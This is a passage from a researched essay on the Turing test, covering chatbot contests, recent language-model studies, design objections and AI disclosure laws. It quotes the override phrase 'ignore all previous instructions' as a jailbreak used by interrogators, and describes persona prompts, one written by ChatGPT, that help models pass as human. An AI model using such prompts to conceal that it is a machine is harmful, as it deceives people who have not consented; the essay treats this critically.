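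Mitsuku, the last major winner, took the prize in 2013 and every year from 2016 to 2019. Steve Worswick, a British programmer, spent more than 15 years writing replies for its character, a teenage girl from Leeds. *How Human Can You Make a Chatbot?* (Link, 2020) explains that Mitsuku still worked by matching patterns but could also store what a user said. If someone typed "I like tea", it could bring up the tea later.

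Mitsuku usually evaded questions by joking. When Link asked who had created it, it named Donald Trump and added that it thought it had already said so. This avoided the question as much as PC Therapist's stock quotations did, but Link enjoyed it and even began to feel a connection. Mitsuku was probably the most enjoyable of the contest winners to talk to. Pandorabots, the company behind it, did not want to deceive users, and its head of product told Link that chatbots should identify themselves as bots. In its conversation with Link, Mitsuku also used the phrase "you humans", which would reveal it as a machine in any Turing test.

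By 2019, the Loebner Prize contest had moved away from Turing's test. Members of the public judged the programs that year, with no human witnesses for comparison. Loebner had died in 2016, and no contest has been held since 2019. Nobody ever won the $100,000 prize or the smaller one-off prize for passing in text alone.

### Eugene Goostman

The most famous claim of a pass came from a contest that the University of Reading held at the Royal Society in London on 7 June 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. Thirty judges held five-minute typed conversations with no set topics. Ten of them, or 33%, took a program called Eugene Goostman for a human. The university announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time, because it had fooled more than 30% of the judges.

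Eugene's programmers, Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen, gave it the character of a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine, who wrote English as a second language. His age excused gaps in his knowledge, and his nationality excused odd grammar and misunderstandings. He could also be cheeky and ask questions of his own, which used up time.

Critics immediately pointed out that the 30% mark was Turing's forecast, not his criterion. Eugene also exceeded it by only one judge, and a result of 10 out of 30 is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 19% and 51%. It was also unclear why this should count as the first pass, since PC Therapist had fooled half its judges in 1991. The organisers answered that earlier contests had restricted the conversation, which is a fair distinction but does not justify the 30% mark.

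Eugene's character, a 13-year-old boy with poor English, drew the most criticism. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked a web version of Eugene which was bigger, a shoebox or Mount Everest. Eugene said that it could not choose just then and asked where Aaronson was from. A real 13-year-old with poor English could have answered Aaronson's question. The character therefore excused failures that a real boy would not have had, as long as the judge didn't press Eugene.

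In Eugene's defence, Turing allowed the machine all sorts of tricks, and his rules do not forbid it to play a child. One remedy would be to compare the program with real boys from Odessa who speak the same level of English, but the PARRY experiments suggest that this would not be enough. Colby compared PARRY with real paranoid patients, and even the version with random replies went undetected, because nobody in the interviews was trying to detect it.

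Eugene's chat had some charm, and the boy's bad manners were funny for a while. But someone who wanted an answer, or even a companion who remembered the subject, would have been better off looking elsewhere.

### Is the test to blame?

The contests show that a program can do well in a short test with untrained judges by avoiding their questions. A judge with no experience of such programs may not be able to tell in seven minutes whether a strange reply comes from an eccentric person or a machine, and may feel rude asking again.

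This counts mainly against the contests. Changing the subject would fail almost immediately against an examiner as persistent as the one in Turing's sonnet example. The New Atlantis rightly observes that Turing treated a responsive answer, more than a correct one, as the sign of thought. The 1991 rules forbade much of the questioning that shows whether an answer is responsive. The poor results of 1995 support the same conclusion, although the contest changed both its judges and its rules that year, so nobody can say which change mattered more.

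Turing is partly to blame. The conditions in his forecast were close to those Eugene faced, and in 1952 he specified that the jury should not be experts on machines. Such judges need enough time, the freedom to ask anything, a real wish to catch the machine and perhaps some practice.

A stricter test of this kind would make evasion a poor strategy. But some judges would still have found Clay too knowledgeable, and the opinion of the judge who preferred PacMan would still not have counted.

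## How language models do in Turing tests

Large language models first took Turing tests in the easier two-party form. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) describe a study published in 2023 with over 1.5 million players. Those who chatted with a bot for two minutes recognised it in only 60% of games. In a later experiment, the best version of GPT-4 passed for human in 49.7% of its games, compared with 66% for real people.

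Machines did much worse in three-party tests, in which the interrogator can compare the machine with a person. Interrogators correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time. Jones and Bergen (2026) report the first passes in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The two, then cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, released the study as a preprint in March 2025, and the journal PNAS published it in May 2026.

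### The three-party experiment

Jones and Bergen recruited 284 people, 126 of them psychology undergraduates at their own university and the other 158 from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator had two chat windows side by side, one for a human witness and one for a machine, and could type up to 300 characters at a time. After at most five minutes, the interrogator said which witness they thought was human and gave a reason. The software delayed the machine's replies in proportion to the length of the messages, so that speed would not give it away.

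The experiment produced 1,023 games. They were short, with a median of eight messages in just over four minutes.

Three of the machines were language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5, its older GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. The fourth was a version of Weizenbaum's ELIZA. Every language model had a prompt telling it that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. The prompt also contained the instructions for human players, recent news and some local knowledge, such as the university's current psychology courses.

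For some games, Jones and Bergen added a persona prompt, which told the model to play a young, rather introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had picked this prompt after trying five prompts on seven models.

With the persona, GPT-4.5 had a win rate of 73% and LLaMa one of 56%. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. ELIZA won 23%, and GPT-4o, which never had the persona, won 21%. The two groups of participants differed quite a lot:

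| Machine witness | Wins against undergraduates | Wins against Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 74 of 107 (69%) | 111 of 147 (76%) |
| LLaMa with persona | 49 of 108 (45%) | 90 of 139 (65%) |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 18 of 65 (28%) | 32 of 76 (42%) |
| LLaMa without persona | 14 of 53 (26%) | 33 of 70 (47%) |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 20 of 73 (27%) |
| GPT-4o without persona | 9 of 54 (17%) | 18 of 71 (25%) |

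### What 49 wins out of 108 can prove

A machine passes this kind of test when researchers fail to find a win rate below 50%. That makes the statistics awkward, as LLaMa's result with the undergraduates shows.

If the interrogators were only guessing, LLaMa would win about 54 of its 108 games, with a standard deviation of √(108 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 5.2 games. It won 49, which is 0.96 standard deviations below 54. On a bell curve, the probability of scoring that low or lower when interrogators guess is about 0.17. Jones and Bergen report a probability of 0.08 for the same 0.96, which looks like a slip, but both probabilities are above the usual threshold of 0.05. So there is no good evidence that these students could tell LLaMa from a person.

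There is no good evidence that they couldn't, either. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true win rates reasonably compatible with the result, is

```
0.454 ± 1.96 × √(0.454 × 0.546 / 108) = 0.454 ± 0.094
```

or roughly 36% to 55%. It includes 50%, at which interrogators do no better than a coin. It also includes 40%, at which they pick the right witness three times in five.

A careless experimenter could exploit this, because smaller experiments are easier to pass. A machine that won 3 games out of 10 would also "pass", since guessing produces 3 or fewer wins about 17% of the time. To show that a machine is as good as a person, an experimenter has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then rule out anything larger. If the limit is five percentage points either way, the whole confidence interval must fit between 45% and 55%. This takes about 385 games,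 even if the machine wins exactly half.

The experiment included ELIZA partly to address this problem. If the interrogators had been clicking at random, ELIZA would have won half its games too, but it won only 11 of 60 against the same undergraduates. The interrogators were evidently paying attention, and the test could detect a poor imitation, though it could still have missed a slight weakness in LLaMa's.

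GPT-4.5's success does not depend on a failure to find a difference, since its intervals run from about 60% to 78% with the undergraduates and from 69% to 82% with the Prolific workers. LLaMa also beat the human witnesses convincingly among the Prolific workers, so only its pass with the undergraduates is doubtful.

Strictly speaking, though, a machine that wins 73% of its games is not indistinguishable from a person. An interrogator who always chose the opposite of their own impression would have identified GPT-4.5 nearly three times in four. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, and that if two real people competed, one might well win most of the games. That is a fair answer to anyone who calls 73% a failure, but the interrogators were clearly picking up on a real difference between GPT-4.5 and the people, and mistaking it for a sign that GPT-4.5 was the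 human.

### Small talk and typos

Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk, rather than asking about sonnets, sums and chess as Turing had imagined. In 61% of games they asked about things like the witness's day or job, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% they asked whether the witness was human. They asked questions that tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

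Interrogators also based their verdicts more on style than on knowledge. They most often cited the witness's use of language, such as a typo (27% of cases). In another 23%, they cited the flow of the conversation, such as a witness repeatedly avoiding questions. Many interrogators relied on just a feeling.

*A moral Turing test* describes a similar reliance on surface features. Its participants read justifications for moral and other choices and tried to tell whether a person or a language model had written them. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time, and length, typos and first-person pronouns influenced their judgments.

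Interrogators were most often right when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message like "ignore all previous instructions" meant to override the model's prompt. Few people tried either method, and those who did may simply have been better interrogators. The popular questions worked less well. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst, perhaps because models have trained on many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind.

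Interrogators also tended to be right when they based their verdict on how a witness handled questions or on something the witness didn't know. One interrogator chose a witness because it had made an error. In 1991, Cynthia Clay's knowledge of Shakespeare made her look like a computer, and ignorance is still decent evidence that a witness is human.

Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was unlike the AI they knew. One wrote that the witness had been sarcastic, and another doubted that an AI would be so rude. ELIZA was only repeating people's words back to them, but in 2025 this no longer seemed machine-like. This probably explains why a keyword program did about as well as GPT-4o, whose polite helpfulness people had learned to recognise.

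### Longer games and better judges

To test the objection that five minutes is too short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 other people from Prolific, who had to keep talking for the full 15 minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona.

GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa won 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%). GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses is barely statistically significant. LLaMa's confidence interval is roughly 48% to 64%, which rules out any serious disadvantage against people. The results of the undergraduate games couldn't rule that out. LLaMa had won 65% of its five-minute games against Prolific workers, so the extra time may have lowered its win rate slightly, but the drop could easily be chance. Jones and Bergen accept that games of an hour or more might be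 harder for the machines.

Length and the freedom to ask questions did make a difference in another study. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, October 2026) reports on 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. The tests covered three language tasks and three vision tasks, ranging from writing captions for images to predicting where people would look.

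The 2025 preprint *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* set out a conversation task in which people and language models talked in pairs and judges later read the transcripts. The judges recognised human speakers 66% of the time but machines only 47%. Blenderbot, an older chatbot, passed for human in 67% of its conversations with other machines, compared with 64% for people talking to people.

Zhang and colleagues then let judges question a person and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, in a live three-party test. The judges were right every time. They could ask about age and family, where the model's answers were unconvincing, or about technical chemistry, where its answers were too expert. Sometimes it replied that it was an AI program and could not discuss politics. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards disabled, 28 new judges made mistakes, although they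 identified the model more often as the number of exchanges rose.

The contrast between the transcripts and the live games supports the main criticism of the PARRY experiment, that readers of a transcript cannot test a witness. It is weaker evidence about current models, because GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 are old. Jones and Bergen's judges also asked their own questions and still failed to identify GPT-4.5 as the machine.

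Expertise does not seem to make judges consistently more accurate. In Jones and Bergen's study, people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no more accurate than others. Zhang and colleagues gave their language tasks to 33 AI specialists, who were better than other judges at recognising a machine's output but no better at recognising a person's. Judges who practised with feedback improved slightly, though this could be due to chance.

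The evidence so far gives the objection about lay judges some support, but not much. None of it comes from a trial of trained experts with something to gain from being right. Jones and Bergen suggest trying expert judges, practice and rewards. Rewards might also affect the human witnesses, since a witness taking part only for course credit has little reason to try hard to convince the judge that they are human.

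### The persona and the Finnish test

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. A sceptic might credit the prompt's author rather than the model, and compare the persona to Eugene Goostman, a chatbot character whose age and poor English excused his failures.

Jones and Bergen answer that every program, including ELIZA, needs instructions, and that a model with no prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. Excuses for a machine's mistakes also help it less in a three-party test, because the machine must seem more human than a real person about half the time.

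These are good reasons to say that GPT-4.5 with a persona passes, but they don't show that the model worked out how to pass. The plain prompt told the models exactly what they had to achieve, and they still didn't adopt a manner that would achieve it. Bergen likewise suggested in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models can appear human-like but may be worse at figuring out what that requires.

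A newer model seems able to describe how a machine can pass as human. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 a short description of their experiment and asked it to suggest a prompt for the machine witness. The prompt described a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone. This person should answer briefly, sometimes forget things or dodge a question, and avoid lists and constant friendly validation. The aim was to pass as an ordinary person rather than to appear intelligent or helpful. Segersven and Henttonen used this prompt with one addition.

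The researchers ran their three-party test in Finnish in May 2026. They expected the model to fail because models have seen far less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. In earlier games of the same kind between people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

Thirty-six people completed the test, each acting as a judge and as a witness for someone else. A judge sent the same question to both witnesses, compared the answers and could then ask another. Games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes, although the median judge asked only five questions. Seventeen judges identified the person, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided.

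The model passed by the criterion that Segersven and Henttonen had registered in advance. But the sample was small, so the interval for the share of judges who were right, excluding the undecided, runs from about 35% to 69%. The study also did not include a weak program like ELIZA to test whether the judges could detect a poor imitation.

In 23 of their 178 question-by-question assessments, the judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human. Only 2 of these assessments were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. Random guessing would rarely be wrong this consistently. These judges expected a machine to write formal Finnish, which was an outdated assumption. They did better when they probed for the known weaknesses of language models.

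This considerably weakens the objection about prompts, because no researcher had to invent the character. But the one addition to the prompt told the model to make each answer about as long as the human witness's, a length no person in the game could have known. Segersven and Henttonen wanted to prevent length from revealing which witness was the machine, and they acknowledge that the instruction may have helped the model.

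### Speech

All these witnesses typed, but *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems that listen and answer in speech, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Twenty-eight volunteers talked to them in a recording studio, in English or Chinese, usually for 20 to 60 seconds. Then 397 people playing an online game listened to these recordings and to conversations between people, and judged whether one of the speakers was human or a machine.

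None of the nine systems passed the Turing test. Listeners judged the systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 87% for real people in English and 70% in Chinese.

If anything, the comparison favored the machines. Li and colleagues excluded recordings in which a system revealed that it was a machine. They also excluded many human conversations in which the speakers interrupted each other, because most of the systems couldn't do that. Listeners could not ask questions.

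Li and colleagues also had people rate the conversations on 18 features. The systems came close to humans in staying logical and remembering what the other speaker had told them, but they were much weaker in rhythm, stress and emotion, and they rarely produced an "um" or an audible breath. Li and colleagues also made recordings of computer voices reading scripted dialogues. These passed for human more often than most of the nine systems did, so the sound of the voice was not the systems' only problem.

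Familiarity with AI helped listeners here, unlike in Jones and Bergen's typed games. Those who knew most about AI were right 78.8% of the time, and those who knew least were right 64.2% of the time. The more knowledgeable listeners may have learned what a synthetic voice sounds like, whereas typed messages offer fewer such clues. The nine systems all date from 2025 or earlier, and speech technology has advanced since then, so the result supports the claim that speech is a harder test more strongly than the claim that machines still fail it.

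### Imitating a particular person

A typed test can also be harder if the machine has to pass for someone the interrogator knows. Wellyanto and colleagues tested a system that imitated a member of their team, using ten years of that person's messages. The interrogators, who were friends and colleagues of that person, chatted with two witnesses for up to ten minutes and had to say which was real. Each round had a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules barred questions like what the interrogator had given the person for their birthday.

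Interrogators chose the real person over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. In ten other rounds, the system competed with a friend imitating the same person, and interrogators chose the system in seven.

Neither result differs significantly from chance, but the sample is small, as in the ten-game experiment. With 13 right out of 20, the interrogators' true success rate could be from about 43% to 82%. Wellyanto and colleagues call the figures only suggestive. They also mention another group's test in which acquaintances of the person could still detect the imitation, though strangers could not. The ban on questions about shared memories presumably made a difference too, since a friend would ask those first.

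### Machines as judges

Some researchers have replaced the interrogator with a machine. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) used GPT-4 and GPT-5 to judge whether answers came from a person or a model, alongside more than 3,800 people who gave one verdict each. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), nine language models played imitation games against one another in 2,160 trials, and a model judged every one.

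Machines have had mixed results as judges. Li and colleagues found nine ready-made AI models unreliable at telling human speech from synthetic speech, so they trained their own model to score the 18 features before judging, and it did well. ChatGPT did poorly on the transcripts from Zhang and colleagues' conversation task until they included one example with the right answer. It then recognised 59% of the human speakers and 56% of the machines.

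A much simpler program did better. It turned each sentence into a list of numbers and learned a boundary between human and machine sentences. It recognised people 65% of the time and machines 67% of the time from single sentences, while human judges who saw the whole conversation recognised only 47% of the machines. However, the program had trained on many labelled examples from the same chatbots. It did slightly worse than people on a chatbot that wasn't in its training data.

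The program also detected Blenderbot most easily of all the chatbots, although human judges found it the hardest to detect. Its text evidently has statistical patterns that people don't notice or don't care about. A machine judge may therefore be useful for catching bots, but it can't replace human judges for measuring how human a system seems to people.

### What a pass now measures

Bergen thinks brainpower no longer separates the AI witnesses from the human ones, because AI can now answer many questions faster and more accurately than people can. He told UC San Diego that the test increasingly measures human-likeness, and that the models had won by making the kind of mistakes a person would make.

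Win rates in these tests mostly measure something other than a model's ability. The persona effect is strong evidence for this, because GPT-4.5 won twice as often with one prompt as with the other, even though it was the same model with the same knowledge. GPT-4o also did no better than ELIZA, although it could write essays and computer programs.

The passes are also weaker evidence of general ability because the interrogators preferred small talk. Shieber's statistical defence of the test depends on questions drawn from the whole range of conversation.

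The term "human-likeness" needs qualifying, because interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human more often than they did real people, who are human-like by definition. Jones and Bergen argue that interrogators compare each witness with their ideas of how people and machines behave. GPT-4.5 matched their idea of a person better than many people did, and ELIZA got some votes because it didn't match their idea of a machine.

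These pictures vary between groups. Segersven and Henttonen treat the test as a measure of whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community, which depends partly on what its members know about each other and about AI. They cite a test among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. The pictures also change over time. Once the Finnish judges learn that a machine can write colloquial Finnish, they will no longer conclude from a missing comma that they are talking to a person.

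## Should a dialogue system aim to be mistaken for a person?

Now that a language model can pass for a person in a typed conversation, its designers have to decide whether they want it to. Many researchers opposed this goal long before any machine could reach it. Their case rests on four premises:

1. The best reply a program can give is often one that no person would give.
2. A program rewarded for seeming human will tend towards safe replies with little in them.
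3. A judge who is trying to unmask a machine is not judging the conversation.
4. A program can pass for a person only by deceiving somebody.

If all four objections hold, a designer who wants a good conversational partner should aim for something other than being mistaken for a person. In 2017, Venkatesh and colleagues gave versions of the first three as their reasons for not using the Turing test on Amazon's socialbots. They did not list the fourth, deception, but it has become the objection with the most political weight, and lawmakers in California, the European Union and China have acted on it.

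### Knowing more than a person

A socialbot that can give the melting point of tungsten should do so to help its user, but in a Turing test it does better to withhold the figure, because an exact answer looks suspicious. A defender of the test can reply that the machine only has to answer as some person might, not as the average person would, and some people know a great deal. The organisers could also let the human witnesses use a search engine, so that an exact figure would no longer look suspicious.

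This defence accounts for single facts, but not for a program that is equally knowledgeable about metallurgy, Finnish grammar and contract law, because no person is like that, even with a search engine. Judges may also be less generous than the defender supposes, as Cynthia Clay's experience with Shakespeare showed.

In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), French proposed that the machine admit to being a computer and get on with the conversation. He thought some question would always expose a machine without a body. In one of his examples, the interrogator asks the witness to press both palms together, fold the middle fingers down until the knuckles touch, and then try to part each of the other pairs of fingers in turn. The ring fingers won't separate. French considered it hopeless to sort such questions into fair and unfair ones. He thought a machine could be a very interesting conversationalist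 without bodily experiences such as falling off a bicycle, much as an unmarried priest can give couples useful advice about marriage.

French was also convinced that no machine would pass in the foreseeable future. Thirteen years later, GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute test in which interrogators were free to ask about fingers but mostly made small talk. One of French's reasons, that the goal was out of reach, is therefore much weaker now. His other reason, that an openly artificial partner can be a perfectly good one, did not depend on that prediction.

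### Aircraft and birds

Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, wanted their fellow AI researchers to move the test from the textbooks to the history books. They thought a truly human-like program would be nearly useless, because there is no shortage of people and the most useful programs are often valuable because they are unlike people.

Hayes and Ford's main comparison is with flight. For centuries, people who wanted to fly copied birds. This was sensible while nobody understood how birds flew, since even the beak might have been essential for stability. Progress came when engineers stopped copying birds and set functional goals. The Wright brothers worked separately on lift, the ratio of power to weight, and the control of pitch and yaw, and they used box kites and launch catapults, unlike anything birds use. People could recognise the aerofoil in a gull's wing only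 after experiments with artificial flyers had produced it. An aeroplane can fly at three times the speed of sound, but it would fail a Turing test for flight because it cannot land on a branch. Hayes and Ford compare hiding a program's inhuman talents to make it seem like a person with gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane.

Shieber had used flight to criticise a badly timed prize. Hayes and Ford use it against the goal itself, where the comparison is weaker. We can measure flight in miles and tons of cargo without mentioning birds, but it is much harder to say what makes social conversation good without mentioning people. Timing, tact and jokes are human customs, and a program that ignores them is a worse conversational partner. Still, a reply that suits a human listener doesn't have to resemble a human speaker's, just as a good nurse doesn't talk to a toddler the way another toddler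 would.

Language models fit Hayes and Ford's argument less well, because the two expected progress to come from abandoning imitation. The models became fluent through pretraining, which is imitation on an enormous scale. Preference alignment then moved them towards the polite helpfulness that makes an assistant easy to recognise. Developers therefore used imitation to build the models but chose a different standard for the finished product. Hayes and Ford were probably wrong to reject imitation as a method, though they may still be right that it shouldn't be the standard.

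### Thin replies and con artists

Venkatesh and colleagues worried that designers would neglect the hard work of finding something interesting and relevant to say if the main measure were whether a reply could plausibly have come from a person. A vague reply such as "Ha, maybe!" would meet that standard in response to almost anything.

The Loebner contests support this, but a defender can blame their inexperienced judges and short conversations. The Finnish test in 2026 is harder to dismiss, because its games were long and the machine still passed while playing a character who gave brief, sometimes evasive answers. A talkative, well-informed character might also have passed, but Segersven and Henttonen didn't try one.

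Hayes and Ford had a related complaint about the skills the game rewards, concluding that passing would take "an artificial con artist" rather than an artificial intelligence. A machine in Turing's three-party game has to persuade the interrogator that the real person is the machine, so it must constantly monitor the impression it makes, conceal any inhuman talent and defend itself against accusations. Hayes and Ford mention a Loebner winner that deliberately mistyped words and backspaced to correct them at human speed, a trick similar to the wrong sum in Turing's paper.

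In a Turing test, the witness keeps track of the impression it makes on the judge in order to win. One might answer that any good talker does this too, since tact depends on it, but a tactful speaker does it for the listener's sake.

Harnad (1992), in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, defends indistinguishability as a scientific criterion. This criterion makes most sense for someone trying to explain the human mind, because a model that can do everything a person can do is a natural target for such a theory. Hayes and Ford reject it even for that purpose, because they think a science of cognition should look for general principles, as aerodynamics applies equally to metal and feathered wings. The disagreement matters a good deal to psychologists but very little to socialbot designers, who aren't trying to explain the mind.

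The test also gives designers little guidance. Hayes and Ford point out that a man who seemed unfeminine in only 10% of what he said would nearly always lose the original party game, so a near miss scores about the same as a complete failure. Blay Whitby, in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, likewise objects that the test is all or nothing. Win rates partly solve this, because they show which of two failing machines came closer. But a new prompt alone can double a win rate, as it did for GPT-4.5, so a higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean the model itself has improved.

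### What the judge is looking for

Amazon's third reason is that the judge should assess the experience of the conversation, not try to expose the program. These aims lead to different conversations. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, typing random letters was one of the best ways to catch a language model, but someone talking for enjoyment would have little reason to do that.

Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues (2019) base their approach in *Beyond Turing* on this difference. They want researchers to ask "Can the computer serve?" instead of "Can the computer think?", and to treat the program as the user's partner instead of an opponent. Since assistants often begin with "How may I help you?", the paper proposes that they end with "Have I helped you?" This means asking whether the user of a booking system got the task done, or whether a conversation with a socialbot gave the user some companionship.

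They also care whether the people who answer are real users, meaning people with a personal need for what the program offers. Someone paid to test a restaurant guide may ask for Eritrean food, hear the system offer "any kind of food" and accept, because their job is to finish the conversation. A real user who wanted an Eritrean meal would object. By this definition, a Turing test has no real users. The interrogators are there to tell the person from the machine, often for money or course credit, and they lose nothing if a conversation doesn't help them.

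In a small experiment, Eskenazi and colleagues tested how well an onlooker can tell whether a reply satisfied the person who received it. Four raters scored 30 exchanges from each of four collections of dialogues on a scale from 1 to 5, once seeing the conversation only up to the reply and once also seeing the other speaker's next message. In one exchange, a speaker asks how hard a weekend climb will be and is told that it is very difficult, with few places to put hands and feet. The reply scored 5 when raters saw nothing after it, but 3 when they also saw the first speaker change the subject to last week.

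Without the next message, the raters were too generous in 35% of cases and too harsh in 19%. They also agreed less with one another. On recorded telephone conversations, Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for complete agreement) was 0.17 without the next message and 0.35 with it. The raters were the four coauthors, who had proposed the idea they were testing, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures. The general finding is plausible, because a reply can look excellent to an outsider and still bore the person it was meant for.

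A user asked "Have I helped you?" may not know the answer. Someone who has just accepted a wrong melting point will say yes. The best argument for the Turing test's kind of judge is that a hostile interrogator has a reason to check what the system says. But a developer can hire people to look for faults without asking them to guess whether they are talking to a machine.

### Posing as a person

The Turing test requires the machine to pose as human. This wrongs nobody in the test, because the interrogators have agreed to take part and know that some participants are machines. The objection is to using the same program on people who have not agreed to this.

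Daniel Dennett, who had chaired the first Loebner Prize committee, made this objection in an essay for The Atlantic in May 2023. He called programs that pass for real in digital settings "counterfeit people" and described them as the most dangerous artifacts in human history (quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*). Dennett argued that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed. Companies and governments that can produce fake people in any number can use them to distract and confuse the public and to play on its fears, until people go along with their own subjugation. *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (Wadler, 2023) reproduces this passage at more length. Dennett wanted the law to treat making such programs much as it treats forging money.

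Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, called the essay alarmist, and its claim about human history is hard to defend. Its comparison with money is more useful than its rhetoric. Forged banknotes also harm people who never accept them, because shopkeepers start to doubt genuine notes too. Something similar already happens in Turing tests, where interrogators often take real people for machines.

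However, the premise about deception counts only against programs that people mistake for humans, not against human-likeness itself. A socialbot can tell users that it is a program and still hesitate, tease and tell stories as a person would. Experiments are needed to show whether this disclosure spoils the conversation, but regulators have acted without waiting for the results.

### What the law requires

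California's bot law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive them in order to sell something or influence a vote. It doesn't cover a bot that pretends to be human merely to keep somebody talking. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable, but according to a California Assembly analysis, the disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people who deal with the bot. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have widened the law, but it stalled in committee in August 2025.

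A second Californian law, Senate Bill 243, covers companion chatbots and took effect on 1 January 2026. *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025* (Mithani, 2025) lists such chatbots among the main subjects of that year's legislative session. As enacted, the law applies to systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, the operator must give clear notice that it is not. The operator must always tell users it knows to be minors that the chatbot is not human, and remind them at least every three hours in a long conversation. The law excludes customer-service bots, simple voice-assistant speakers, and video-game characters that keep to the subject of the game.

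The European rule is broader because it applies whatever the purpose of the conversation. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has applied to providers of AI systems that interact directly with people. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the rule covers systems built for a genuine two-way exchange that communicate with the person without a human intermediary. The user must know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. In June 2026, the EU postponed most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left this rule's date unchanged, as the law firm Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* (2026) points out. Guidelines that the Commission published in July include AI companions in the rule's scope, according to the law firm Addleshaw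 Goddard.

The Act makes exceptions for some law-enforcement systems and for cases in which it is obvious that the system is artificial. Pinsent Masons quote the Act's wording, under which this must be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The Commission reads this exception narrowly and ties it to an average member of the system's intended audience, so a chatbot for children or older people will more often need a notice. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough notice, and neither is a vague label such as "agent".

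On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments published interim measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the measures cover services to the public in China that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants, education and question-answering are not covered if they involve no such interaction. Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must also display pop-up reminders and flag every two consecutive hours of use. The measures ban virtual partners and virtual family members for minors. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about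 30,000 US dollars), which is small by European standards.

Whether the Chinese measures apply depends on what a service provides rather than what it was built for, so it is hard to say whether they cover a general assistant that someone treats as a friend every evening. Article 50 avoids this difficulty because it covers nearly every chatbot.

None of these laws forbids a program from sounding human, but under California's companion law and Article 50, the duty to disclose depends partly on how convincing the program is. *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives visible mechanical parts and a robotic voice as signs that can make an AI system obvious. A socialbot that would do well in a Turing test has no such signs. The better it imitates a person, the more clearly its provider has to say that it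 isn't one, and a program that opens with this notice fails the test because the judge already knows what it is.

### The case for keeping the test

Researchers still have reason to run Turing tests. A written benchmark has fixed questions, and once these are on the web, a model may have trained on the answers. An interrogator makes up questions on the spot and can press a witness who gives a weak answer. Zhang and colleagues' live games showed how much this can help.

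Ordinary conversations with users are just as hard to memorise as those in a Turing test. The Turing test adds an adversarial interrogator and a real person for comparison, but so far interrogators have made rather poor use of their freedom to ask anything. A designer can also prepare a machine for the test without knowing the questions, by trying out persona prompts beforehand.

A better reason to keep the test is that its result is useful. Jones and Bergen regard it as a measure of whether a machine can stand in for a person without anybody noticing. That matters to employers who might replace staff in online chats, researchers who pay strangers to fill in surveys, and people looking for a partner.

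Suppose that one account in twenty on a dating site is a bot. Suppose also that the site's members judge as well as the people who played against GPT-4, who judged the machine to be human in about 50% of games and real people to be human in 66%. Of 1,000 accounts, 50 would be bots, and the members would suspect 25 of them. They would also suspect 323 of the 950 real people, so only about 7% of their suspicions would be correct. Real members would probably be more trusting than players who had come to look for machines, so they would wrongly suspect fewer people and miss more bots.

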